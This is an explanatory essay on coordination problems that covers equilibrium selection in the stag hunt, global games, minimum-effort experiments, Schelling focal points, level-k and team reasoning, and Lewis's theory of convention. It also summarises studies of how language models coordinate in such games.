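# Why agents with shared goals miscoordinate: equilibrium selection, focal points and conventions

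## Why agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate

In a coordination problem, two or more agents want the same outcome, could reach it in more than one way, and have to choose separately. In the usual example, two people want to meet at one of three places but cannot talk. Neither cares which place it is. Each gets 1 if both go to the same place and 0 otherwise, so each cell of the payoff table needs only one number.

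| | Second person: place 1 | Second person: place 2 | Second person: place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First person: place 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **First person: place 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **First person: place 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, a Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player would do better by changing only their own choice. The meeting game has three obvious equilibria, the cells that contain a 1. It is a pure coordination game, in which each outcome gives all players the same payoff, so their interests coincide completely. More specifically, it is a matching game, in which players succeed only if they choose the same option (in a divergence game, they succeed only if they choose different ones). Equilibrium selection is economists' term for the question of which equilibrium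 players will or should reach when a game has several.

Suppose both people pick one of n places at random. Whichever place the first person picks, the second has a 1/n chance of picking it too. That is one in three here, and one in a hundred if there are a hundred places. The chance is much lower with more people. Four people choosing at random among three places all end up together one time in 27. Random choice is nevertheless a Nash equilibrium, because if your partner picks at random, every place gives you the same chance of meeting, and you can't do better by choosing differently. So two people can be in equilibrium, each doing as well as possible given what the other does, and still miss each other most of the time.

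### The regress of expectations

Two intelligent people may not be able to solve this problem by reasoning about each other. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis traced the reasoning they would need. If Ann wants to go where Ben will go, she can try to predict his choice by putting herself in his position. She finds that he should go where she will go, so to predict his choice she needs to know where he expects her to go. If Ben reasons the same way, his expectation depends on where he thinks Ann expects him to go.

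Lewis calls Ann's expectation about what Ben will do a first-order expectation, her expectation about what Ben expects a second-order expectation, and so on. The number of expectations grows quickly with the size of the group, because each person has to consider what each of the others expects of everyone else. Someone in a group of m people can have (m − 1)ⁿ different expectations of order n about a single matter, so a member of a group of ten can have 729 third-order expectations about it.

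Reasoning about what Ben expects can tell Ann where to go only if she starts with a belief about his expectations. Suppose she believes that Ben expects her to expect him at place 2. She can infer that Ben will expect her to go to place 2, so he will go there, and she should too. But knowing that Ben is rational and wants to meet doesn't give her that initial belief. It gives her only conditional statements, such as "if Ben expects me at place 2, he will go to place 2", and the same statement is true of places 1 and 3. Adding more levels of reasoning about each other's expectations doesn't supply the missing belief.

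The trouble comes from having several equilibria. Lewis shows this by proving that two rational players can reason their way to the equilibrium of a pure coordination game if it has only one equilibrium and finitely many options. At least one option in such a game is never the best answer to anything the partner might do. A rational player ignores it, and the partner knows this. The smaller game that remains also has an option nobody would use, and the process repeats until each player has one option left. (The proof fails for three players and for games with infinitely many options.) In the meeting game, the players can't rule out any place this way, because each place is the best answer if the partner goes there.

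An appointment would solve the problem. On Lewis's account, it supplies the missing expectation at several levels, because each person sees the other agree and sees the other seeing it. People who can't make an appointment need another source for that expectation, such as an option that stands out or a memory of what they did last time. They might also look to the payoffs.

### When one equilibrium pays more

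If one meeting place is better than the others for both people, they will often both go there. But aiming for the outcome that is best for everyone can be a mistake if missing it would bring a large loss. Lewis gives a game in which both players get 3 if both take the first option and 1 if both take the second. If the row player takes the first option and the column player the second, both lose 26. The row player should take the first option only if more than 90 percent confident that the column player will too. At 80 percent, the second option is the better choice, even though the two players' interests are identical.

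The standard example of this problem is the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can leave and catch a hare alone. In the version below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the hunter who chooses the row.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

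This is no longer a pure coordination game, since the hunters get different payoffs when they make different choices. It still has two equilibria in which each hunter makes a definite choice, stag/stag and hare/hare. Both hunters prefer stag/stag, which is payoff dominant, meaning that it is better for every player than any other equilibrium.

Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag is worth 4p on average, and hunting hare is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Stag is therefore the better choice only when p is above 2/3. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and so sets p at 1/2, expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare. This makes hare/hare the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a symmetric game with two options is the one whose action is the better choice against a partner equally likely to do either.

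A second method gives the same answer and is useful for asymmetric games. For each equilibrium, we calculate what each player would lose by being the only one to deviate, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. A hunter who deviates from stag/stag gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1, so the product is 1. A hunter who deviates from hare/hare gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2, so the product is 4 and hare/hare is risk dominant.

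Talking would not help much. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in a game like this one, a hunter who has decided on hare still wants the partner to hunt stag, because the hare hunter then gets 3 rather than 2. Such a hunter would promise to hunt stag anyway, so the promise carries little information.

### Theories of which equilibrium players should choose

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to settle such cases by picking a single solution for every game. They apply payoff dominance first and use risk dominance only where payoff dominance does not decide, so their solution to the stag hunt is stag.

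The argument for that ranking is that the hunters know they would persuade each other to hunt the stag if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion in silence. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) reply in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* that this comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one agent, when the theory needs to explain how separate agents reach that conclusion. They also describe a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts the same bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both people do best if both accept, but van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate, even after talking to the stranger. Harsanyi later came to a similar view, and in 1995 he replaced payoff dominance with risk dominance.

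Harsanyi and Selten's definition of risk dominance covers more than two players and is based on an account of how expectations form. Everyone knows that the solution will be one of the two equilibria, but not which. An imagined observer assumes that each hunter assigns some probability to the other hunting stag, that every value of this probability is equally likely, and that the hunter makes the best choice given that value. In the game above, a hunter chooses stag only when the probability exceeds 2/3, so the observer predicts stag with probability 1/3. Harsanyi and Selten then assume that the hunters start with this prediction as their own belief. Against a partner who hunts stag a third of the time, stag has an expected payoff of 4/3 and hare 7/3, so both hunters choose hare. In harder games, a further procedure adjusts the beliefs step by step until they form an equilibrium, but this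 game doesn't need it because both hunters choosing hare is already an equilibrium.

The weak point in Harsanyi and Selten's argument is that they assume all those probabilities are equally likely rather than deriving it, though it's a reasonable guess about people who know nothing. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gets the same result without this assumption in games with two players and two options. It does so by dropping the assumption that the players know the payoffs exactly. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possibilities, and each player sees them with a small private error.

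In a simplified hunt, a share of the stag is worth 1 if both hunt it, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. A hare is worth x, whatever the partner does. If both hunters know that x is, say, 0.7, then both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and nothing decides between them. Now suppose each hunter has to estimate x by counting hares in the forest.

1. A hunter whose estimate is above 1 goes after hares, since a hare is then worth more than a stag.
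2. Consider a hunter whose estimate is 1 or a hair below. The partner's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is roughly an even chance that the partner has already gone after hares. The stag is worth at most about 1/2, the hare almost 1. This hunter takes the hare too.
3. Both hunters can work this out, so the level above which everyone hunts hare is lower than 1. The same reasoning applies at the new level, and keeps applying until the level reaches 1/2, where an even chance of a stag is worth exactly as much as a hare.
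4. From the other end, a hunter whose estimate is below 0 hunts stag regardless, and the mirror image of the argument pushes that boundary up to 1/2.

So each hunter takes the hare if the estimate is above 1/2 and the stag if it is below, which is the risk-dominant choice in each case. In the table's 4-and-2 hunt, the stag is worth choosing only if the partner chooses it with probability above 2/3. The incentives are the same as in a simplified hunt with x = 2/3, which is above the 1/2 cutoff for taking the hare.

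Strangely, this result holds however small the errors are. With perfect information there are two equilibria, but with tiny private errors there is only one. This happens because the errors destroy common knowledge, the condition in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A hunter who sees good reason to hunt stag still has to worry that their partner fears they have seen too many hares.

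This result depends on three assumptions, though. First, the range of possible payoffs must be wide enough that each action is sometimes best whatever the partner does. Otherwise, the chain of reasoning never starts. Second, the hunters must follow that chain to its end. Van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau did not credit his hunters with such reasoning, since they would abandon the stag for a passing hare. Third, the hunters' errors must concern something they share. If each hunter instead has a small, independent chance ε of finding an unusually tempting hare, stag hunting can survive as an equilibrium as long as (1 − ε) is at least the value of an ordinary hare. With a one percent chance of temptation, two hunters could keep hunting the stag even if an ordinary hare were worth 0.95.

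Public information, such as a market price that everybody can see, may also bring back multiple equilibria. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, note that whether the equilibrium is unique depends on how precise the private signals are relative to the public ones.

With more than two players, the two theories no longer give the same answer. Take a hunt that succeeds only if all n hunters join, where a share of the stag is again worth 1 and a hare is worth x. The global-games argument selects the hare if x is greater than 1/n. Under Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance, the threshold is instead the solution to x = (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹. Both thresholds are 1/2 for two hunters, but for ten they are 0.10 and about 0.18. David Frankel, Stephen Morris and Ady Pauzner extended the global-games result to any number of players and actions, for games in which a higher action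 by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the rest. These games still have a unique outcome, but which one it is may depend on the fine details of the errors. Nobody knows those details for a real group of people, so it is hard to call that a prediction. Under both theories, the good equilibrium becomes more fragile as the group grows.

### The minimum-effort experiments

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports a famous test of that last claim. Texas undergraduates played a stag hunt with seven levels of commitment instead of two. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each round paid a student 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the student's own effort.

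Everybody earns $1.30 if all choose 7, and 70 cents if all choose 1. A student who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns 10 cents. Every outcome in which all choose the same number is an equilibrium, and everyone earns the most when all choose 7.

The main groups had 14 to 16 members, and the experimenters announced the lowest effort after every round. Some of the students then played a version in which effort cost nothing, returned to the original payoffs, and finally played the same game in pairs. Crawford (1991) gives the figures in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*.

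| Condition, in order of play | Group size | What the students did |
|---|---|---|
| Effort costs 10 cents a unit | 14–16 | Choices scattered at first; 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
| Effort is free | 14–16 | 84% chose 7 at once; 96% reached it by round five |
| Effort costs 10 cents again | 14–16 | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |
| Same cost, same partner throughout | 2 | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |
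| Same cost, new partner every round | 2 | Choices drifted with no clear trend |

The large groups collapsed to the worst equilibrium, and did so again after a period in which nearly everyone chose 7. This is evidence against payoff dominance as a description of how people behave. The students probably understood the game, judging by their behaviour when effort was free. Crawford attributes the collapse to strategic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty only about what the other players will do.

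High effort is harder to justify in a larger group. If the only choices are effort 1 and effort 7, then 7 is better when the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. In a pair, a student only has to be slightly more than 50 percent sure of one person. In a group of 15, all 14 others have to choose 7, and if they choose independently, each has to be over 95 percent likely to do so. A student could therefore think each of the others is likely to choose 7 and still be right to choose 1.

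One cautious student is enough to lower the minimum for everybody, and once the low minimum is announced, the others have good reason to cut their own effort. In Crawford's simplified model of the large group, the good equilibrium breaks down as soon as a single player leaves it. When players meet in random pairs, it can survive as long as fewer than half of them have switched.

The results for pairs fit this explanation well. In a two-person game with these payoffs, any two effort levels are tied on risk dominance, so the criterion favors neither, and when partners changed every round, choices didn't settle on one level. A student with a fixed partner could keep choosing 7 for a few rounds, hoping the partner would learn to follow. Most fixed pairs reached the highest effort level this way, even though the same students had just seen their large group fall to the lowest.

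### Language models in the stag hunt

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 language models from seven developers through 38 games. One game is a stag hunt with the payoffs in the table above, and another is a riskier version in which the stag is worth choosing only if the partner chooses it with probability above 3/4. The prompts gave the rules in words, used neutral letters in place of "stag" and "hare", and included the full history of play. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other and copies of themselves. The nine frontier models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against fixed opponents, such as one that always picks the same option.

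Across the coordination games, the models made matching choices in 62 to 85 percent of rounds. This spread is narrow compared with their cooperation rates in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, which ran from 1.5 to 71.5 percent, and it suggests that models from different developers are about equally good at ending up on the same option as their opponent. The matching rate doesn't show whether pairs hunted stag and got 4 or settled for hare and got 2, because a pair that chose hare in every round would also have a perfect score. It also pools the two stag hunts with four other games, including matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching.

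### Equal payoffs

These methods all rely on payoff differences between the options, and the meeting game at the start has none. Payoff dominance cannot select a place because no place is better for both people, and risk dominance cannot because every place is equally good against a partner who might be anywhere. Harsanyi and Selten accept in their theory that players may have no way to be sure of coordinating in a perfectly symmetric game whose options carry no labels that everyone knows. The global-games argument determines a player's choice at every estimate except the one where the two options are equally good, and the options in the meeting game are always equally good.

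People do better than that in practice. In a related experiment by van Huyck and his colleagues, which Crawford also describes, students in groups of nine each chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned more the closer they were to the group's median. Every equilibrium paid the same, but the students seem to have used the numbers themselves to coordinate.

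## Focal points: choosing the option that stands out

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people coordinate by using the names of the options, which a payoff table leaves out. He gave puzzles to an informal sample of a few dozen people, each of whom had to match an unseen partner's answer. When asked to name heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When asked to meet someone in New York City without having agreed on a place or a time, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

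Schelling called such solutions focal points. A focal point is an equilibrium that players converge on because it is salient, meaning that it stands out to all of them. Grand Central has no special merit as a meeting place, but Schelling's respondents lived around New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from there to New York arrive at Grand Central. People from elsewhere might well have gone somewhere else. He thought finding a focal point takes more imagination than logic, since the clue can be an analogy, a symmetry or what happened last time.

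Lewis made the idea more exact in *Convention*, where a salient option is unique in some conspicuous respect, and the players notice this, expect each other to notice it, and so on. It doesn't need to be the best option. If a square has three pleasant cafés and one notoriously bad one, two people who care only about finding each other could do well to meet at the bad one.

### Three kinds of salience

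Schelling's respondents might have chosen heads for more than one reason. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) separated three of them in *The Nature of Salience*.

- An option has **primary salience** for you if it is the one that comes to mind, or the one you would pick if nothing depended on it.
- It has **secondary salience** if you expect it to have primary salience for your partner. You might prefer tails yourself and still say heads because you think most people would.
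- It has **Schelling salience** if it is the answer given by a rule that singles out one option, so that two people who both use the rule are sure to match. "Choose the smallest positive whole number" is such a rule, and "choose a number you like" is not.

To compare these explanations, researchers usually measure a group's coordination with the coordination index, the chance that two different people drawn at random from the group gave the same answer. If n people answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is the sum of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) over all the options, divided by n(n − 1).

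Suppose that six out of ten players choose A, three choose B and one chooses C. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of players, 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 match, so the index is 36/90, or 0.4. Random choice among three options would give 1/3 on average. Schelling's 36 heads and 6 tails give an index of about 0.75, against 0.5 for random choice. The normalised index is the index multiplied by the number of options. It is 1 when people do no better than chance, and its maximum is the number of options. For the ten players above it is 1.2.

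Mehta and colleagues gave the same open-ended questions to two groups. The first group could write any answer they liked, and the second earned money by matching a partner's answers. People trying to match agreed far more often. When asked for a boy's name, about 9 percent of the first group wrote "John", compared with half of the second. When asked for any day of the year, 6 percent of the first group chose Christmas Day, compared with 44 percent of the second.

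In these two cases, the coordinators could have been choosing what they thought most people would pick. Other answers are harder to explain that way. The pickers chose blue most often, while the coordinators chose red. Asked for a number, 11 percent of the pickers wrote 7, which was among their most popular answers, but 40 percent of the coordinators wrote 1. If the coordinators had accurately predicted what people pick and copied it, they wouldn't have chosen 1. They may instead have looked for a rule with a single answer. But the experiment didn't record what they believed about the pickers, so they could also have guessed wrongly what the pickers would choose and copied that.

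### Does salience give anyone a reason?

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert denied the seemingly obvious claim that a rational person with nothing else to go on should choose the salient option. Gilbert (1989) discusses a phone call that is cut off, which the two speakers can resume only if one calls back and the other waits. Suppose it is salient that the original caller should ring again, and both speakers know this. The caller has a reason to ring only if the other person will wait, and the other person has a reason to wait only if the caller will ring. Neither can infer what the other will do just from the fact that this combination stands out.

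This is the same regress of expectations, except that one option now stands out. Gilbert accepts that people follow salience and are lucky to do so, but she claims that reason doesn't lead them to it and that they "act blindly."

Her argument leaves open two explanations for why people succeed. One adds a fact about human psychology to the players' beliefs, and the other changes the question each player is trying to answer.

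### Starting from a player who doesn't think ahead

Level-k models take the first approach. They begin with an imagined level-0 player, who ignores the partner and tends to pick whatever option appeals to them. A level-1 player makes the best choice against a level-0 partner, a level-2 player makes the best choice against level 1, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy models, each player expects partners to be a mixture of all the lower levels.

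Suppose level-0 players choose Paris 40 percent of the time, and Rome and Prague 30 percent each. Two of them would match only 34 percent of the time. A level-1 player who knows these figures should always choose Paris, because it gives the best chance of matching a level-0 partner, 40 percent. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner to choose Paris and does the same. A slight preference for Paris among level-0 players, who don't think strategically, is therefore enough to make all the strategic players choose it. This works even if there are no level-0 players, as long as the others believe there are.

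This answers Gilbert's objection by accepting most of it. Choosing Paris is rational for someone who believes that people lean towards it, but that belief comes from experience of people, not from the idea of rationality. Lewis had allowed for something similar when he suggested that people might pick the salient option as a last resort, or expect others to. But the explanation works only if an unthinking partner would lean towards one option and the players agree on which.

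### Asking what we should do

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the other reply, team reasoning. A player who reasons this way asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what you will do?" The player looks for the rule that would serve both players best if both followed it, then does their part. Van Damme and Carlsson had objected that the case for payoff dominance treats a group as if it were one agent. Team reasoning turns that assumption into a hypothesis about how people actually think.

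Level-k reasoning and team reasoning predict different choices when the option that stands out is slightly worse. Consider a game in which two players must match on one of three options, where two interchangeable options pay each player 10 and the third pays each player 9. A level-0 player would probably choose a 10. So would a level-1 player, even one who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose any of the three. Two players who each choose one of the 10s at random match half the time and average 5. Two team reasoners would see that they have no way to tell the two 10s apart, so they would both choose the 9 and get 9 every time.

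A good rule must also be one that both players will think of. Suppose two players try to pick the same brick from ten, two of which are red and another of which has a faint crack. If both choose a red brick at random, they match half the time. The rule "choose the cracked brick if you see the crack, and otherwise a red one" guarantees a match when both see the crack. If each has an independent chance v of seeing it, the rule succeeds with probability v² + ½(1 − v)², which is more than one half only if v is above 2/3. So a feature that picks out one option can be a worse guide than a feature that picks out two, if people are too likely to miss it.

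Gilbert could still ask why one player should expect the other to reason as a team member. Even if both do, they may find different rules for choosing. One may notice that a list has only one foreign city, while the other notices that it has only one capital, and each must again guess what the other will do. Team reasoning changes the problem from coordinating on an option to coordinating on a rule, which helps when one rule is much more obvious than the others.

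### Amsterdam and Nottingham

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested the two theories against each other with one experiment in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. Participants saw short lists of options and either picked one freely, guessed what someone picking freely had chosen, or tried to match a partner. The guesses show directly what people expected others to pick, which the earlier experiment did not. Cognitive hierarchy theory predicts that people trying to match will choose much the same options as people who are guessing, whereas team reasoners should abandon those options when another is easier to single out.

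The Amsterdam results fitted team reasoning. One list there was Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, where only Mannheim isn't a capital. Only 17 percent guessed that a picker had chosen Mannheim, but 44 percent chose it when they had to match. The Nottingham results fitted cognitive hierarchy theory. Given Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, 51 percent guessed that a picker had chosen Paris, and 61 percent chose it when they had to match. There was little sign in Nottingham that people were looking for the odd one out.

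The averages over all the questions show the same difference. In Amsterdam, the normalised index rose from 1.27 for guessing to 1.85 for coordinating, while in Nottingham it rose only from 1.98 to 2.18. The Nottingham participants could already predict each other's picks quite well, so they had less need for another method. Bardsley and colleagues thought each group had skilfully found the kind of reasoning that suited its problem. But the two groups saw different lists, so the contrast isn't good evidence that Dutch and English people reason differently.

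Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, are less impressed by people's skill at using focal points. They gave students in San Diego lists of two American presidents and one Chinese city, and varied how famous each was. Two paired students earned $5 each if they chose the same option. The students first shuffled the options on cards, so they couldn't match by choosing the first one listed. Other students guessed what someone else had picked, or were paid for agreeing on which option was different from the rest. The table gives the share who chose the city.

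| Options | Guessing | Coordinating | Finding the different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 46% | 64% | 87% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 51% | 38% | 92% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 16% | 22% | 80% |

Nearly everyone could identify the option that was different when told to look for it, but they used that difference to coordinate only when all the names were fairly obscure. When the list included Lincoln and Washington, they coordinated no better than chance. Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that famous options lead people to abandon team reasoning and think instead about what others will pick, even where that can't produce agreement.

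That explanation doesn't fit the second row perfectly. Free pickers chose Shanghai 40 percent of the time and each president about 30 percent of the time, so a level-1 player who knew this would have chosen Shanghai. Perhaps the difference was too small for the students to rely on. A rule that everyone can find when asked may still fail because people don't think to look for it.

### When the players want different focal points

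All of these games pay both players equally. Schelling believed that focal points would also work when interests partly conflict. He tried another heads-or-tails question in which matching on heads gave one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails reversed the amounts. If all the players had chosen the side that paid them $3, nobody would have matched. But most chose heads in both roles, 16 of 22 people in the first and 15 of 22 in the second.

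Players coordinated much less well in later experiments with real money. In Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), players chose between X and Y. When a match paid both players $5, 76 percent chose X, which gives a 64 percent chance that two players match. When matching on X paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, and matching on Y reversed those payoffs, the chance of a match fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent they would get by tossing coins. With $6 in place of $5.10 it was 46 percent, and with $10 it was 47 percent.

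Most players chose the option that favoured their partner when the payoffs differed by ten cents, and the option that favoured themselves when the difference was larger. A level-k model can produce this reversal. Suppose a level-1 player thinks there is a 53 percent chance that the partner will choose the option that favours the partner. Giving way is then worth 0.53 × $5, or $2.65. Holding out is worth 0.47 × $5.10, or about $2.40, so the player gives way. If the larger payoff is $6, holding out is worth $2.82, so the player holds out. Two level-1 players fail to coordinate in both cases, because both give way in the first and both hold out in the second.

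A ten-cent difference should hardly affect team reasoners, since "both choose X" would still be a good rule for the pair. The results therefore suggest that even a trivial conflict of interest stops people thinking as a team. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found a similar divide when they varied the stakes. Higher stakes increased coordination on the salient label when the payoffs were symmetric, but made no difference when they were asymmetric.

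### Focal points for language models

In 2026, a team of computer scientists gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models. In the standard prompt, they listed the options and told the model that its partner was another language model. The table shows the average normalised index for the human participants and for two families of open-weight models. The figures for each family pool the answers of several large versions.

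| Questions and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam: pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam: guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam: coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham: pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham: guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham: coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models' lead over people is largest in picking, where they aren't trying to agree with anyone. People have different tastes, so their free picks are scattered, and they agree much more when they have a reason to. The models already agree when picking freely and gain little from being told to coordinate. Much of their success probably comes from similar training giving them similar habits, which is a kind of primary salience and needn't involve any reasoning about a partner.

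The researchers report that people still outperform the models at guessing and coordinating on the Nottingham questions, but this depends on the model. In the table, people coordinate slightly better than Qwen and worse than Llama. Their advantage is clearer on some questions. When the options were winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, nearly everyone who had to match others' choices picked money, and the group scored 4.33 out of 5. The models scored 2.71 and most often chose chocolate.

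The models also chose options for features that few people would notice. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many human participants chose 2000, while models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. That rule works if both players think of it. The models also chose central options, those around which the others are symmetric, more often than people did. When they found no distinguishing feature, they tended to choose the first option on the list.

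Longer reasoning did not clearly improve coordination in GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that the researchers tested at low, medium and high reasoning effort. At high effort, when prompted to think like someone from Nottingham, the model often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league, instead of 2000. With more reasoning, it found more ways an option could stand out, which gave it more chances to disagree with its partner.

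Asking for the culturally relevant answer worked better overall. This prompt told the model that it and its partner were both from Nottingham, or both from Amsterdam, and asked it to choose accordingly. Qwen's coordination index rose from 1.92 to 2.80 on the Amsterdam questions and from 2.14 to 2.31 on the Nottingham ones, and Llama's also rose on both. On a question about times of the week, the models now almost always chose Saturday night, as most people had. The prompt also changed the partner from a language model to a human, so the gain may not come from the cultural hint alone.

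It didn't help with a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, where people trying to match favoured Florida. A different prompt, which recommended the option most unlike the others, led the models to choose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Their index was then 2.86, almost the same as the human score of 2.88. But a model that chose Ontario would not match a person who chose Florida, and the index doesn't measure this because it is calculated separately for each group.

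The researchers therefore also mixed GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's answers. On the Nottingham coordination questions, the normalised index was 0.87 lower for the mixed group than for people alone. The cultural prompt narrowed this gap to 0.49, while the prompt to choose the most unusual option widened it to 1.04.

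## Conventions: choosing what was done before

Most coordination problems recur. Two friends who meet in town this week will probably want to meet again next week, and by then both will remember where they met. Schelling listed precedent among the clues that create focal points, and Lewis built a theory of convention on it.

Suppose Ann and Ben both go to place 2 and meet there, whether by agreement or by luck. Place 2 now stands out from the other places because it is where they met. Next week, each may tend to repeat what worked, or expect the other to repeat it, or expect the other to expect them to. Any of these gives them a reason to go back. If both do, they have two precedents, and after a few more weeks they stop making appointments. Each goes because they expect the other to be there, as has happened every week so far.

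The precedent can even be fictional. In one of Lewis's examples, someone tells a friend about two people who lost each other in the subway and met again at Charles Street. If the two friends lose each other the next day, both might head for Charles Street, whether or not the story was true. In a large population, people don't need to know the same precedents. An American driver who has seen thousands of cars keep to the right can infer that an oncoming driver has seen other cars do the same.

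### Lewis's definition

Lewis's final definition has five clauses. For the drivers of a country, keeping to the right is a convention if:

1. Everyone keeps to the right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to keep to the right.
3. All drivers have roughly the same preferences about who drives where.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone keep to the right, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Everyone would prefer that everyone keep to the left, provided that at least all but one did.

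All of this must also be common knowledge among the drivers. Lewis then relaxes the definition to allow for occasional exceptions.

The fourth clause is stricter than the condition for a Nash equilibrium, in which you might still be glad if someone else changed their choice. Lewis imagines partygoers who all dress alike but would enjoy having a badly dressed guest to sneer at. None of them wants to dress differently, but this isn't a convention in his sense because some of them hope that others will.

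The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary, since people could have settled on something else. The alternative doesn't have to be equally good. Traders may keep accepting money that is heavy or spoils, because refusing what everybody else accepts would be worse. Penalties don't make a practice less conventional either. The police fine Americans who drive on the left, but if everyone else drove on the left, a sensible driver would do the same and risk the fine.

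### When a precedent points two ways

No situation repeats exactly, so following a precedent means doing something similar to what was done before. Suppose Ann rang Ben yesterday, the line went dead, and Ann rang back. Today Ben rings Ann and the line goes dead again. Following yesterday's precedent could mean that Ann rings back, because she did so yesterday, or that Ben does, because he made the original call.

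Yesterday Ann made the original call and also rang back. Today Ben made the original call. Following yesterday's example could mean that Ann rings back again, or that the original caller does, which is now Ben. If Ann follows the first analogy and Ben the second, both ring and find the line engaged. If Ann follows the second and Ben the first, both wait. Either can happen even though they remember yesterday perfectly and agree about what happened.

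Lewis points out that every precedent is ambiguous in this way, because whatever Ann and Ben do today, some description makes it the same as what they did yesterday. Precedent works because people ignore most of these descriptions as artificial and tend to notice the same few, so it can guide only agents who are alike in this respect.

More precedents help if they rule out one of the two analogies, as when Ann and Ben remember many dropped calls, some started by her and some by him, and the original caller always rang back. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone company used to cut off local calls after three minutes. The residents soon had a convention that the original caller rang back, which lasted about a decade, until the company stopped cutting off calls. Lewis thought that a rule making the called party, or even the older person, ring back would have worked almost as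 well.

### From shared evidence to shared expectations

The regress of expectations had no starting point, because knowing that Ben is rational told Ann nothing about where he expected her to go. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden, in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), set out how a precedent supplies one. In their reconstruction of Lewis, a fact *indicates* something to a person if having reason to believe the fact gives that person reason to believe the other thing as well. Call the fact that drivers here have kept to the right for years "the record". Four conditions are enough:

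1. Everyone has reason to believe the record.
2. The record indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe it.
3. The record indicates to everyone that drivers will keep to the right tomorrow.
4. Whatever the record indicates to one person, it also indicates to that person that it indicates the same thing to everyone else.

Conditions 1 and 3 give Ann reason to expect drivers to keep to the right. Condition 2 gives her reason to think that Ben has reason to believe the record, and condition 4 gives her reason to think that he would draw the same conclusion from it. So she has reason to think that Ben, like everyone else, has reason to expect drivers to keep to the right. This is a new conclusion that the record indicates to her, so condition 4 applies again, and she has reason to think that Ben has reached it too. The steps can continue without limit.

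The fourth condition is that people share inductive standards and have reason to think so. This is the condition that fails in the telephone case. Yesterday's call may indicate to Ann that she should ring, but she can't assume that it indicates this to Ben.

### Do people need to know that they have a convention?

Ken Binmore argued in 2008 that Lewis was wrong to require common knowledge for a convention. Almost nothing can become common knowledge in a large society, because that would take something like a public event at which everyone sees everyone else watching. Yet drivers keep to the same side of the road without common knowledge.

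The best reply is that Lewis's requirement is weaker than it sounds. On Cubitt and Sugden's reading, it concerns what people have reason to believe, so nobody has to work through the infinite series of beliefs. Lewis doubted that people often have expectations above about the fourth order. Some philosophers, including Peter Vanderschraaf and Giacomo Sillari, see less difference between his notion of common knowledge and the standard one. But even the weaker requirement seems stronger than a convention needs. A driver who keeps to the right out of habit, without ever thinking about what other drivers believe, is just as safe as one who has thought about it. Common knowledge explains why a thoughtful person can rely on a convention, but a convention can probably exist without it.

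Tyler Burge objected in 1975 to the requirement that people know of an alternative. He imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Their use of that language is surely conventional, since they could have learned another with the same effort, but they would deny it.

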